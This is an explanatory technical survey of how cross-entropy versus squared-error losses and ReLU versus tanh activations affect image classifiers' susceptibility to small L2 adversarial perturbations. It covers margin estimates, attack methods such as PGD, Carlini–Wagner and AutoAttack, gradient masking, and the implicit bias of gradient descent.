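# How the training loss and the activation function affect a neural classifier's vulnerability to small L2 perturbations

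## The losses, the activations and the fraction of inputs that can be flipped

A neural classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one number per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Such networks classify ordinary images well, but a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make the prediction wrong. The changed image is called an adversarial example. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's prediction. They measured size by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or ordinary straight-line distance. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the changes they found averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. For GoogLeNet, a network for the larger photographs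 of ImageNet, the average was 0.19%.

Building a classifier involves choosing a loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and an activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. The usual loss is cross-entropy, and the most familiar activation is ReLU. Researchers have used proofs, experiments and measurements to study whether other choices would make a network harder to fool. They often use one word for several things, so the definitions come first.

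### Cross-entropy and squared error

Write z_1, …, z_K for the logits of K classes and y for the correct class. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), and people commonly read these as probabilities. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the number that softmax gives to the correct class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it in a form that makes its behaviour plain:

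−log p_y = log(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)), with the sum over every wrong class k.

Only differences between logits enter. The loss never reaches zero, and it falls further whenever the correct class pulls further ahead of the others.

Squared error is the sum of squared differences between the output z and a fixed target vector t, Σ (z_k − t_k)². The simplest target is one-hot: 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, prefer simplex targets, which are K vectors of length one that point as far away from each other as possible. With ten classes, any two of them are about 96 degrees apart, compared with 90 degrees for one-hot targets. With two classes, they reduce to −1 and +1. With either kind of target, the loss has its minimum at a finite output, and overshooting is penalized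 as much as falling short by the same amount. For example, with a one-hot target, a correct-class logit of 3 gets the same penalty as a logit of −1.

Squared error on the softmax outputs is a different loss from squared error on the raw logits. It cannot exceed 2, and its gradient becomes very small when softmax saturates, meaning that one class has nearly all the probability. Reports of results with "squared error" do not always specify the version.

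Accuracy gives little reason to rule out squared error. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared squared error with cross-entropy on 28 combinations of network and dataset, and squared error did as well or better on 22 of them. Cross-entropy had a slight edge in computer vision, although the two were close on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Squared error needed a higher learning rate, and a rescaled loss for tasks with 42 or more classes.

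### Activations inside the network and at its output

ReLU returns max(0, u) for an input u. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative u instead of returning zero. Both are piecewise linear, and so is any network whose only other steps are linear. In such a network, each input lies in a polytope, a flat-sided region within which every logit is a linear function of the input. *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this property.

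Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and saturates, meaning it becomes nearly flat, once u is beyond about 3 in either direction. Softplus, (1/α) log(1 + exp(αu)), is a rounded ReLU. The two differ most at u = 0, by 0.69/α, so they are almost identical when α is large. SiLU and GELU, which are common in recent networks, are also smooth and similar to ReLU, but they dip slightly below zero for negative u.

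An activation's position matters as much as its shape, because a hidden activation acts on every unit between layers, while an output activation acts only on the final scores. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) trained three versions of DenseNet, an image network. The first used softmax outputs with cross-entropy, and the second used softmax outputs with squared error. The third, labelled "tanh", replaced softmax with a 128-output tanh layer, one-hot targets with random codewords, and cross-entropy with squared error. Comparing the third version with the first changes all three at once and leaves the hidden activation the same.

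*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by contrast, reports what happened when tanh and several other functions replaced ReLU as the hidden activation in an image network. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) reports a similar swap in ResNet-18, another image network. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020) places tanh on the last feature layer, whose values the final linear layer combines into logits.

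Two studies of tanh networks had opposite results, but one used tanh at the output and the other in the hidden layers, so neither result is evidence about the other. Saito and Roy's tanh-output network kept 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the DeepFool attack, against 3% for the ordinary network. The hidden-tanh network in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* failed to converge when its training included large L2 perturbations.

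### Margins and the flipped fraction

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their logits tie for the highest value. An input's margin is its L2 distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. No perturbation shorter than the margin can change the prediction. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives this guarantee as the practical reason to care about the margin.

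In what follows, "margin" always means an input's distance to the decision boundary, but other work also uses the word differently. For support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, it traditionally means the smallest such distance over all training points, as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes. Many papers on deep networks use it for the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. Elsayed and colleagues distinguish the logit gap, which is easy to compute exactly, from the distance in input space, which is intractable to compute for a deep network.

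The flipped fraction F(ε) is the share of correctly classified test inputs whose predicted class can be changed by a perturbation of size at most ε. Since an input's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its predicted class, F(ε) is also the share of these inputs with a margin of at most ε. F is therefore the cumulative distribution of the margins, and the ε at which it reaches one half is the median margin.

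Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robustness in this way, with slightly different bookkeeping. Their robustness curve counts inputs that the network already gets wrong as failures from the start, so it begins at the ordinary error rate r and equals r + (1 − r)F(ε). Most papers report accuracy under attack, and the conversion is simple:

F(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack) / (accuracy without attack).

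An attack can miss a perturbation that exists, so a measured value is a lower bound on the true one.

The whole curve matters because two classifiers' curves can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared CIFAR-10 networks under a limit on the change to each pixel. With a limit of 1/255, a network trained adversarially (explained below) had an error of 0.38 and one trained with a different robust loss had 0.43. At 8/255 the order reversed, with errors of 0.92 and 0.73. A new loss or activation may therefore improve robustness at one perturbation size and reduce it at another. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness they surveyed, 12 tested only one size.

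### Estimating a margin from the logit gap

Since exact margins are out of reach, much of the theory relies on an estimate that treats the network as linear near the input. Let g(x) = z_y(x) − z_k(x) be the lead of the correct class over some other class k. For a small perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

The prediction reaches the boundary with class k when the right-hand side is zero, so δ must satisfy ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side can be no more negative than −‖∇g(x)‖ ‖δ‖, and it gets there when δ points straight against the gradient. The shortest δ that works therefore has length

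g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖,

and the estimated margin is the smallest such value over all the other classes. In words, the margin is about the logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient with respect to the input.

For a linear classifier the estimate is exact. Take two inputs and three classes with logits

- A: 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5
- B: 0
- C: 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4

At the point (1, 1), the logits of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1, so the prediction is A. C has the second-largest logit, one below A's. The gradient of the difference between A's and C's logits is (0, 2), with norm 2, so the boundary with C is 1/2 = 0.5 away. B's logit is two below A's, but the gradient of that difference is (3, 4), with norm 5, so the boundary with B is only 2/5 = 0.4 away. The nearest wrong class is therefore B, even though C has the larger logit, and the margin is 0.4.

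Now double every logit. The lead doubles, the gradient doubles with it, and their ratio stays as it was.

| At the point (1, 1), correct class A | Original | All logits doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B, C | 2, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Logit gap | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Squared error on raw logits, one-hot target | 2 | 13 |
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Doubling all the logits of any network, linear or not, leaves its decision boundaries unchanged. It cuts cross-entropy to about a third of its value and raises squared error more than sixfold, but makes no input easier or harder to flip. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* reports similarly that a longer vector in the last feature layer lowers the training loss but is just as easy to turn into another class's region. Hu and colleagues point out that an attack that raises the squared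 error of a correctly classified image may only scale up the network's output and leave the class unchanged.

The loss gradient is also a poor guide to the margin. In the two-class case, Guo and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the input has norm (1 − p_y)‖∇g‖. With only classes A and B, this norm is 0.60 in the example. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces it to about 0.0000001 but leaves the margin at 0.4. An attack that follows this gradient can stall in ordinary floating-point arithmetic even though the boundary has not moved, which is one form of gradient masking.

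The estimate can be badly wrong when the classifier is not linear. Suppose the lead of the correct class is tanh(5u) for a single input u, and take u = 1. The boundary is at u = 0, so the margin is 1. But tanh has saturated at u = 1, where the slope is only 0.0009, so the estimate is about 1,100. For a piecewise-linear network, the formula is exact as long as a ball of the estimated radius fits inside one linear region, which is a strong condition for a deep network.

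Hein and Andriushchenko turned the estimate into a guarantee. They replace the norm of the gradient at x with the largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball of radius R around x. The prediction provably cannot change within a distance equal to the gap divided by that norm, or R if R is smaller. One can choose the R that makes this distance largest. Their theorem requires continuously differentiable logits, and their experiments use softplus instead of ReLU.

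*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the plain estimate can greatly over- or underestimate individual margins, but that its average gave very similar results to the average from a slower, more careful search. DeepFool is a compromise between these two methods. It computes the linear step, takes it, linearises again and repeats until the class changes.

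### From pixel limits to L2 distances

Most experiments bound the largest change to any single pixel value, the L-infinity norm, rather than the L2 norm. For CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the customary limits, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. If each of d input values changes by at most e, the sum of the squared changes is at most d·e², so the L2 norm is at most e√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. A limit of 2/255 therefore allows an L2 norm of at most 0.43, and 8/255 allows at most 1.74.

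L-infinity experiments can show that a network is weak against L2 perturbations much more easily than they can show that it is strong. Göpfert and colleagues set out the relevant norm inequalities, which imply that the flipped fraction at an L-infinity limit of e lies between the L2 flipped fractions at e and at e√d. If 90% of inputs flip at an L-infinity limit of 2/255, then at least 90% flip at an L2 size of 0.43. If only 10% flip at 2/255, the L2 fraction at 0.43 could still be much higher, because an L2 attack can concentrate its whole perturbation on a few pixels. It follows only that at most 10% flip at an L2 size of 0.008, which is too small to be of interest.

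### Training, and the question of what moved

Natural training minimises the loss on unperturbed data. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, minimises the worst loss within reach of each training input:

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

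At each training step, an attack perturbs the inputs to raise the loss, and the optimizer then updates the weights using the perturbed inputs. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss and moves the result back into the allowed set if it falls outside.

Adversarial training shows how far the flipped fraction can be reduced. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected figures for 186 adversarially trained models. The 20 CIFAR-10 models built for L2 perturbations of size 0.5 average 91.79% accuracy on clean images and 76.36% under attack, a flipped fraction of roughly 17%. Their clean accuracy is about 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary models with matching architectures. For the 98 models built for 8/255, the flipped fraction is roughly 39%, whereas the naturally trained network that Risse and colleagues tested got essentially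 every image wrong at that size. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured L2 distances to the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the training method affected these distances much more than the architecture did.

A different loss or activation might lengthen the margins, which would shift the curve of F(ε) to the right. It might also leave the boundary in place and only deprive attacks of the gradients they follow. Accuracy under a single attack cannot distinguish these cases, so for each piece of evidence we need to ask whether the choice moves the boundary or only makes it harder for attacks to find.

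In Hu and colleagues' results, the measured benefit of squared error over cross-entropy depends heavily on the attack. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, once with cross-entropy and once with squared error on raw outputs and simplex targets. Both networks reached 95% clean accuracy. PGD at 2/255 flipped about 91% of the correctly classified images for the cross-entropy network and 68% for the squared-error network. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, flipped about 97% and 96%, respectively.

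## How the flipped fraction is measured, and how the measurement can mislead

Researchers measure the flipped fraction by attacking the network with a search algorithm and calculating the share of correctly classified test images for which the search succeeds. The result depends on the network and on the quality of the search, and a new loss or activation can affect both.

### Lower and upper bounds

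An attack gives only a lower bound on F(ε), because a better search might succeed where it failed. An upper bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change an image's prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee is one example. An image with a certificate at size ε cannot flip at that size, so the share of images without such a certificate is an upper bound on F(ε). Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this approach is sound but much harder to carry out than an attack.

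The two bounds can be close. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested an MNIST network trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its clean accuracy was 98.38%. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the attacks reduced accuracy to 93.96%, and a proof showed that no attack could reduce it below 93.32%. The flipped fraction was therefore between 4.5% and 5.1%.

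Without certificates, comparisons between networks are less reliable. If an attack flips 90% of images for one network and 60% for another, the true fractions could still both be 95%. Proving that the second network is harder to flip would require an upper bound below 90% on its true fraction. Without that bound, the best available evidence is that many different strong attacks all flip about the same fraction of its images.

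### How the attacks work

PGD, the attack used in adversarial training, searches for a perturbation no larger than a fixed size ε. It starts at the image, or at a random point within ε of it, and repeatedly steps along the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. If a step goes too far, PGD returns to the nearest allowed point. For L2 perturbations, each step follows the gradient divided by its L2 norm. The loss is usually cross-entropy, even if the network was trained with a different loss, but any function of the logits can be used.

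Because PGD divides the gradient by its norm, only the gradient's direction matters. A gradient of size 10⁻⁹ works as well as one of size 1, as long as the computer can represent it accurately.

DeepFool uses the logits rather than the training loss. It repeats the linear margin estimate described earlier, stepping each time to the nearest estimated boundary, until the prediction changes. The steps often end on the boundary itself, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. They note that this greedy method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner often found smaller ones in their tests. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.85, compared with 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, the averages were 2.11 and 1.36. Margins estimated with DeepFool can therefore be several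 times too large.

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack also uses logits. It picks a wrong class t as the target and looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ), 0 ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive until class t has the largest logit and zero afterwards. The constant c sets their relative weight, and the attack chooses it through 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w. This tanh is separate from the network's activation function. The attack can also restart from several random points near the image. To find the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong class, one runs the attack for each target and keeps the smallest result.

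Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term. On MNIST with random targets, the logit version always succeeded, with an average perturbation of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with an average perturbation of 4.35. Three versions that used softmax probabilities without a logarithm succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines four attacks and counts an image as flipped if any of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that choose their own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls. One of these raises cross-entropy. The other raises the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

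DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. In the earlier three-class example, with logits of 2, 0 and 1, the ratio is −1/2 both before and after every logit is doubled. The basic form needs at least three classes, and the targeted form that AutoAttack uses needs at least four, so experiments with two classes need a different loss.

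| Attack | What it uses | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | Gradient of the loss on softmax outputs | Success or failure at one size |
| DeepFool | Logits and their gradients | A perturbation that changes the class |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | Differences between logits, and their gradients | A small perturbation that changes the class |
| AutoAttack, first PGD | Gradient of cross-entropy | Success or failure at one size |
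| AutoAttack, second PGD | Gradient of the logit ratio | Success or failure at one size |
| AutoAttack, FAB | Logits and their gradients | A small perturbation that changes the class |
| AutoAttack, Square Attack | Logits only, with random search | Success or failure at one size |

The attacks that look for a small perturbation estimate a margin for each image, so one run gives the whole curve of F(ε), whereas PGD needs a separate run for each value of ε. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard for benchmarks, but Croce and Hein, who introduced it, recommend it only as a minimum test.

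### How the loss can disable an attack

With two classes, let m be the correct class's logit minus the other's, and let p be the softmax probability of the correct class, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). An attack must bring m below zero to flip the prediction. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss that depends only on m is the gradient of m times the slope of the loss with respect to m.

For cross-entropy, this slope has size 1 − p, as in the earlier gradient formula. For squared error on softmax outputs, the correct class adds (1 − p)² to the loss. Since p changes with m at the rate p(1 − p), the slope of this term has size 2p(1 − p)². The wrong class adds an equal term, which doubles the slope but does not affect the argument.

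| Logit gap m | Cross-entropy, 1 − p | Squared error on softmax outputs, 2p(1 − p)² | The logit gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |

In exact arithmetic none of this would matter to PGD with two classes. Both losses fall as m rises, so both gradients point in the same direction, and PGD discards their size. The trouble comes from rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p rounds to exactly 1 once m is above about 17. Croce and Hein write the cross-entropy gradient for any number of classes as

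(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, with the sum over the wrong classes.

If p_y rounds to 1, the part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's logit disappears, and the attack follows a distorted direction. At a logit gap of about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, and the whole gradient vanishes. Squared error on softmax outputs has much smaller gradients at the same gap, so these problems begin at smaller gaps.

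Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of some attack objectives to small gradients. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a constant c large enough to start the search was far too large near the boundary. This explanation fits objectives that use the target's probability directly, but not cross-entropy aimed at a target class. With two classes, that loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, and its slope has size p, which is nearly 1 at a confidently classified image. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, prove that with many classes, too, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy vanishes only after the network has become confident in the target. Lowering the cross-entropy of a wrong class is therefore much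 less likely to stall on a vanishing gradient than raising that of the correct class.

Squared error on raw outputs fails in a different way. Suppose a two-class network has a single output f, targets of +1 and −1, and a boundary at f = 0. For an image of the first class, the loss is (f − 1)² and its slope has size 2|f − 1|. If training has fitted the image perfectly, f is 1 and the slope is zero, so an attack that starts at the image has no direction to follow. If f is 1.1, PGD moves away from the boundary, because a small step towards it lowers the loss from 0.01, even though the loss at the boundary is 1. A random start may avoid the problem, and an attack that lowers f directly always does.

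Cross-entropy is a better loss for attacking such a network, even though the network was not trained with it. With ten classes and perfectly fitted one-hot outputs, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only e/(e + 9), or 0.23, which is far from saturation. Attacking each network with its own training loss can make the network whose loss is worse for attacks look less vulnerable than it is.

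### How tanh can disable an attack

The slope of tanh at u is 1 − tanh²(u), which is about 0.00018 at u = 5 and 0.000000008 at u = 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(u) rounds to exactly 1 when u is above about 9, and a slope computed from that value is zero. DeepFool can fail at values of u well below 9. In the earlier example with tanh(5u), its first step would go far past the boundary and change the class, so the algorithm would stop and return a margin about a thousand times too large.

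If tanh is applied separately to each class's final score, an attack can easily avoid this problem by using the scores from before the tanh, because tanh never changes their order.

Saturated hidden layers are harder to work around because they shrink the gradients of the logits themselves, so switching to a logit-based loss does not help. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so three layers with slopes of 0.01 shrink the gradient by a factor of a million. An active ReLU unit has a slope of 1 however large its input. Softplus, SiLU and GELU are smooth and also have slopes close to 1 at large positive inputs, so the problem with tanh is its saturation, not its smoothness.

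An image with a small gradient can also be far from the decision boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee applies if the gradients stay small throughout a ball around the image, but if they are small only at the image, the boundary may be close.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives figures for both situations. The first network was a naturally trained ResNet-50, attacked on 10,000 ImageNet images with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.25%, or about 25 images. The cross-entropy gradient had an average L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) of 0.030 on images where PGD failed and 3,021 where it succeeded. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero, so the images on which PGD failed had small gradients but not long margins. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average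 was 11.8 where PGD failed and 86.8 where it succeeded. AutoAttack left that network with 35% accuracy, so many of its images with small gradients probably had longer margins.

### Rounding errors in practice

The best-known case of rounding is defensive distillation, which reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. During training, it divides the logits by a constant, such as 100, before the softmax, and the division is removed afterwards. The network therefore learns much larger logits, and Carlini and Wagner found that the average L1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Most gradients of the softmax outputs then rounded to zero, which stopped DeepFool and an older attack based on cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack succeeded on every image, but it needed a larger average L2 perturbation than without distillation, 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10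 and 2.2 instead of 1.76 on MNIST. Distillation may therefore have lengthened the margins a little, but by far less than the failure of the older attacks suggested.

Croce and Hein tested another published CIFAR-10 defence with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. PGD with cross-entropy flipped 2% of the correctly classified images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, flipped 41%, and AutoAttack as a whole flipped about 50%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, even though it doesn't move the decision boundary.

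Yu and colleagues worked out how large that constant, c, should be when the attack multiplies every logit by it before computing cross-entropy. While the prediction is still correct, the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the two largest logits is proportional to c(1 − p), where p is the correct class's probability after scaling. The number format limits the size of the rounding error, so the error's relative effect is smallest when c(1 − p) is largest. This product is small when c is very small, and also when c is very large, because the softmax saturates. With two classes, the best scaled gap by this formula is about 1.28, where p is about 0.78. Their attack recalculates c before every step.

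They tried this on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with L2 perturbations of size 0.5. Accuracy under PGD with ordinary cross-entropy was 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. With the scaled loss, the difference was at most 0.07 points. Croce and Hein also found that the choice of attack loss made only a marginal difference for L2. Both results come from networks trained to resist attacks, so they are little evidence about naturally trained networks, whose logit gaps may be much larger.

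Long training may cause masking even without a deliberate defence. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026), most of the networks used ReLU, and training minimized cross-entropy. When training continued for many epochs past the best test loss, inputs far from the boundary increasingly had tiny loss gradients, many of which rounded to zero. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, became much less effective on those inputs. One would expect this from a loss that keeps falling as the logits grow. A network trained with cross-entropy could therefore seem to become more robust only because it was trained for longer.

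Burfitt and colleagues also expect the fast gradient sign method to give more reliable results on ReLU networks, because a single linear step suits a piecewise-linear function. If so, comparisons that use only this attack could make smooth activations look more robust than they are.

### Warning signs

Gradient masking is common in published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on it. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper also lists five signs that an evaluation has gone wrong.

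Two of the signs appear in the measured curve. If success levels off below 100%, or falls as ε grows, the search is failing. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so a sound attack should flip every image once ε is large enough. Success should also rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran this check on their own networks and found that accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as ε grew. A failed check may be due to the attack alone, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method could not flip every image on some datasets, even with very large perturbations.

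The other signs come from comparing attacks. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so a direct attack is suspect if adversarial examples made on another network work better. An attack with many steps should also beat a one-step attack. If random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, the gradients are misleading.

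Some masked networks show none of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five tests. In one comparison on 100 ImageNet classes, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 65.4% to 70.3%. When PGD averaged 25 gradients at each step to cancel out the noise, accuracy was 62.7%, lower than without the defence.

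### Checks that suit the cause

If the softmax has saturated, the attack should use logit differences or divide the logits by a suitable constant. The DLR loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits, and the attack that uses it was the most dependable part of AutoAttack across Croce and Hein's 49 deterministic models. The accuracy it left was always less than 12 points above that left by the best single attack, whereas with cross-entropy the gap reached 89 points. Rescaling the logits does not always work, though. Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method still failed against defensive distillation after rescaling, and they could not explain why.

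If hidden layers have saturated, a gradient-free attack is more informative. Square Attack uses only the logits, so near-zero gradients do not hinder it in the same way. But it is a weak attack when gradients are useful. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with L2 perturbations of size 0.5, it left accuracy about 10 to 12 points higher than the full AutoAttack ensemble did. If Square Attack beats PGD, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, but losing to PGD is only weak evidence against masking.

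An attacker can also adapt the attack to the network. Athalye and colleagues run the network as usual to compute its outputs, but when they compute the gradient, they replace a layer that hinders the attack with a similar function whose slopes are more useful. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. They developed this method for layers with no usable derivative, but note that it also works on differentiable networks. For a saturated tanh network, an attacker could keep tanh when computing the outputs and use a function with a steeper slope when computing the gradient.

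A transfer test is especially convenient when two networks differ only in their loss or activation. Carlini and Wagner suggest making adversarial examples on an ordinary network, strengthening them until that network is confident in the wrong class, and then trying them on the network under test. Their examples fooled distilled networks without using those networks' gradients. Examples made on a ReLU network can test its tanh counterpart in the same way, and each one that fools the tanh network is a real flip at the measured size of its perturbation.

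## What theory says about the loss

A proof about margins does not depend on the strength of an attack, so it avoids the measurement problems described above. But most of the theorems concern simple models. They also tend to bound the smallest margin among the training points (the "training margin"), whereas the flipped fraction depends on the margins of all the test inputs.

*Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy and squared error on softmax outputs have the same minimizer, which is the true probability of each class given the input. This result does not determine the network's outputs in regions without data. If a gap separates two classes, many boundaries through the gap fit the data equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one the network learns. The algorithm's tendency to produce some boundaries rather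 than others is called its implicit bias, and it depends on the loss.

### Why cross-entropy drives the weights to infinity

A linear classifier for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, computes w·x from an input x, where w is a vector of weights, and predicts the sign of the result. Its cross-entropy loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) over the training points. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector v classifies every training point correctly (y v·x > 0).

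*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent drives the weights w to infinity when some vector v separates the classes, meaning that y v·x > 0 for every training point. The gradient of the loss is a sum over the training points of −y x, each multiplied by a positive number. Its inner product with v is therefore a sum of negative numbers, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step size makes this gradient shrink towards zero, so the weights must grow without limit.

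The boundary depends only on the direction of w, and the direction does converge. Once the weights are large, each point's share of the gradient is proportional to about exp(−y w·x), so the points with the smallest y w·x dominate. If the smallest value is 10 and another point has a value of 20, the second point has only about 0.00005 times the weight of the first. In the end the updates combine only the points nearest to the boundary, known as support vectors. The limiting direction is that of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which solves this problem:

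minimize ‖w‖² subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training point.

At the SVM solution ŵ, the nearest training points have y ŵ·x = 1, so they are 1/‖ŵ‖ away from the boundary. Minimizing ‖w‖ therefore makes the training margin as large as possible. Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights after t steps are ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows at most like log log t. The starting point does not affect the limiting direction.

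The loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the gap between the training margin and its best value shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum did not change the direction the weights converged to, but using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, did.

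With K classes, each class k has a weight vector w_k, and the limit minimizes the sum of the ‖w_k‖² subject to a logit gap of at least 1 at every training point. This differs slightly from maximizing the training margin, because the distance from a point of class y to the boundary with class k depends on ‖w_y − w_k‖ and not on the separate norms.

### The cost of an intercept

Most classifiers also have an intercept b, so their output is w·x + b. The theorem still applies if we treat b as the weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. As Soudry and colleagues point out, the limit then minimizes ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². Gradient descent therefore maximizes the margin against perturbations that could also change the extra coordinate, although real perturbations cannot change it. *Data-Dependent Complexity of First-Order Methods for Support Vector Machines* (2025) notes the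 same effect in SVM software that handles the intercept this way. Shifting all the data by the same amount can change the classifier, even though the distances between the points stay the same.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, derive a bound from this. They assume that the classes are linearly separable and that all the training points, in both classes, have the same coordinate Δ_k along each of several perpendicular unit directions r_k. Write the limiting boundary as w·x + B = 0, scaled so that the smallest difference between w·x for a positive point and w·x for a negative point is 2. Let γ be the best possible training margin. The training margin under cross-entropy is then at most

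1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δ_k²), with the sum over the directions r_k.

The proof starts from the limiting w, which is a weighted sum of positive support vectors minus a weighted sum of negative ones. B is the total weight on the positive points minus the total weight on the negative points. Since every point has coordinate Δ_k along r_k, the component of w along r_k is BΔ_k. These components add B² Σ Δ_k² to ‖w‖² but don't help separate the classes, which have identical coordinates in these directions. The rest of w must therefore separate the classes by 2, which requires a length of at least 1/γ. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖w‖² is at least 1/γ² + B² Σ Δ_k², and the training margin is at most 1/‖w‖.

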